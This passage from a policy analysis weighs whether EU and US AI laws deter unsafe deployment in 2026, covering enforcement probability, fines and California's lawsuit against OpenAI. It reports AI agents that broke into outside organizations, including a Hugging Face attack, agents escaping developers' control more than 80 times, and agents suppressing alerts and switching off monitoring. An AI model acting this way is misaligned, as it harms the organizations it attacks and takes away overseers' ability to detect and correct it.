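Questioning more than 30 companies raises the chance of an examination, the first of the three factors in the detection probability, p. But a questionnaire is a shallow examination because the developer writes the answers. In the invented example, if written questions reached every developer but found only 10% of violations, and half of findings led to a sanction, p would be 0.05, compared with 0.15 when auditors properly examined 60% of launches. The threat of a fine for misleading answers should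 make some developers more candid.

In October, the EU AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after their agents had broken into outside organizations. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). On 6 November it sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission sent the questions because it still lacked an overall picture. The companies had been filing incident reports, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are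 doing.

This is a small version of the comparison between lists. Journalists knew of incidents that the regulator didn't, so developers' reports alone are an unreliable measure of what happened. The gap doesn't prove that a developer broke its reporting duty, since the law may not have covered every incident.

Whether the AI Act covers internal work is in dispute. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. On the official's reading, a developer that skips a safeguard internally risks a European fine only if a model gets out and has such an effect. In the invented example, suppose that happens once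 in every 50 unsafe internal deployments. Then p can't exceed 0.02, and the penalty would have to be at least $15 billion to offset the $300 million gain.

The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. These steps could raise the chance of finding a violation, but opening the channels doesn't show that anyone uses them. Yearly counts of tips received, and of tips that led to a finding, would be more informative.

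None of this yet shows how large a penalty, F, developers should expect. The Commission appears not to have fined any AI developer under the act by early December. When a ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December, the Commission again began with questions, this time to Google, Apple and Meta under a different law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Virkkunen told journalists in November that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow.

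### California's first year

California's SB 53 lets developers write their own safety rules, but ARI points out that the state has no systematic way to check whether developers follow them. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The first public allegation came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. Nolan (2026) reported on 10 February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The case looked like a possible first test of the law, but no penalty appears to have followed by December.

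A second set of allegations is easier for outsiders to check. In May, OpenAI published the framework the law requires and promised to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI assigned no tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, counts at least three violations. OpenAI again said it was complying, and described an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, as the foundation of its safety work. It did publish assessments under that policy, but according to the Midas Project, the policy doesn't cover the risk of losing control of a model, one of the four categories.

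Anyone can read the documents and see whether the tiers are there, so the chances that this kind of breach is examined and found are close to one. A court would have to decide whether the omission is illegal. If it is, and the state still does nothing, the weak point is the last factor, the chance that a finding leads to a sanction. Even if the state did impose penalties, three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

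The incident-reporting half of the law has produced little public evidence. State officials decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his broader bill two years ago instead of vetoing it (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That request isn't evidence that the law deters. A developer may want stricter rules because they would also bind its rivals.

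A year is also a short time to judge a law that legislators designed partly to collect information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence that later policies will need. Developers choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies get the power to verify the developers' claims. The report calls the law a critical first step but finds that California must build its capacity for evaluation and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Both gaps concern verification, so they are relevant to p. The report's summary offers no evidence about F.

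Researchers will at least have a baseline for measuring disclosure. In December 2025, just before the law took effect, CalMatters (2025) reported that a Stanford University group had studied 13 AI companies and found that only three regularly reported incidents. The group's average transparency score for companies had fallen over the previous year. If the group repeats the count in 2027 and finds ten companies reporting, the law has probably changed what companies publish. Researchers would need a separate measurement, such as the re-tests described earlier, to tell whether the companies have also become safer.

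### The states turn to older laws

State attorneys general have so far relied mainly on laws that predate modern AI. Fifteen states demanded records and tighter controls from OpenAI, and Alabama subpoenaed the company on 24 August under its consumer-protection laws, according to Slabe. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on its most advanced models unless a third party oversaw it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued on 16 November.

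The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it had them under control. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

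OpenAI disputes that account. Its spokesperson said in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. He also said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

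The investigation is the best evidence so far that p for internal use isn't zero. The state learned about dozens of failures inside a company's test systems, where outsiders can rarely look. But it started looking only after a high-profile attack on another company, so a developer that quietly skips a test would have little reason to revise its estimate of p.

The figure of 80 includes only the failures that OpenAI noticed. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems, or on written instructions to the model, to control the models they are testing. The Associated Press adds that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A developer with few recorded incidents may have safer models or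 worse monitoring. Even if two companies monitor equally well, an enforcer can't compare their incident counts without knowing how many test runs each company did.

The lawsuit is less informative about F. California is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $200,000. Counting each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack would bring the total to about $1.75 million. A penalty matching the $300 million gain in the invented example would require 120,000 violations. A court could conceivably find that many in a case about misleading the public, because it can count each misleading communication. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson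 over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, and to order secure test environments and better monitoring. Taking back the profits can't deter by itself when detection is uncertain. The order might cost OpenAI more than the lost profits, especially if it slowed the company's research. Other developers can only guess how much OpenAI will lose until a court rules or the parties settle.

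At least eight other states have sued OpenAI over harm that they say ChatGPT has done to children and other users. Those cases could raise what a developer expects to pay after visible harm, but they matter little for a skipped test that hasn't hurt anyone. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers by the end of September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters. The investigation slightly raises the chance of an examination but has so far produced no evidence about F.

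Suing one developer may affect what the others disclose. OpenAI had published more about its failures than the law clearly required, and some of that material now appears in the case against it. Rivals may conclude that they should look less closely for failures or publish less about them. Or they may conclude that they should look more closely and publish more, since the complaint faults OpenAI for withholding information as well as for the incidents. If other developers' voluntary disclosures largely stop in 2027 while outsiders keep finding incidents, it will look more likely that the lawsuit discouraged disclosure.

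### Too early to judge, or already failing?

There are strong reasons to be patient with Europe's regime. The AI Office has had its powers for only four months, and its maximum fine is large enough to matter to a big developer. The office has moved from asking general questions to asking about particular incidents, which is how a serious investigation might begin. Much of the American system hasn't started yet. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois won't require independent audits until 2028.

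Critics of laws without sanctions have a better argument about California. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI lost control of its agents, and two rounds of alleged violations have brought no known penalty. Slabe argues that better reporting rules may reveal more about what happened but can't mark the conduct as wrong. The incidents alone don't prove the critics right, because SB 53 may not have prohibited what OpenAI did. The low maximum fine supports them more strongly. In the invented example, it would be too small to deter even if detection were certain, and waiting won't raise it.

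It is too early to say whether European law deters unsafe deployment. SB 53's fines almost certainly can't deter a large developer with much to gain, though the law may still have an effect through publicity or by supplying evidence for other lawsuits.

The two views lead to different expectations for 2027.

| What to watch in 2027 | If it was only too early | If laws without sanctions are failing |
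|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | Opens a formal investigation, runs its own tests or imposes a fine | Sends more questions and stops there |
| OpenAI's missing risk tiers | OpenAI adds them, or the state penalizes the omission | New models appear without them and nothing happens |
| Incident reports to the states | Rise at first, and include most cases that outsiders find | Stay rare while the press keeps finding cases |
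| Published safety frameworks | Keep specific promises that outsiders can check | Become vaguer, so that they are harder to break |
| California's lawsuit | Ends in enforced changes or a payment close to the gain | Ends in a small payment and no lasting change |

The incident reports will be one of the earlier tests of whether the regime deters. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary of them every year, starting in 2027. If the first summary lists only a few incidents, after a year in which one developer admitted to more than 80 losses of control, then the reporting threshold is too high or developers aren't reporting. The lawsuit may take years, and a case still pending at the end of 2027 would be consistent with either view.

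Better behaviour in 2027 would also be hard to credit to any one law. Besides the new laws taking effect, California's governor has signed two more bills on AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Developers also have their own reasons to avoid another incident like the one at Hugging Face. The clearest sign of deterrence would be if, before anyone was hurt, an enforcer penalized a developer for skipping a test, and random audits then found other developers skipping fewer tests.
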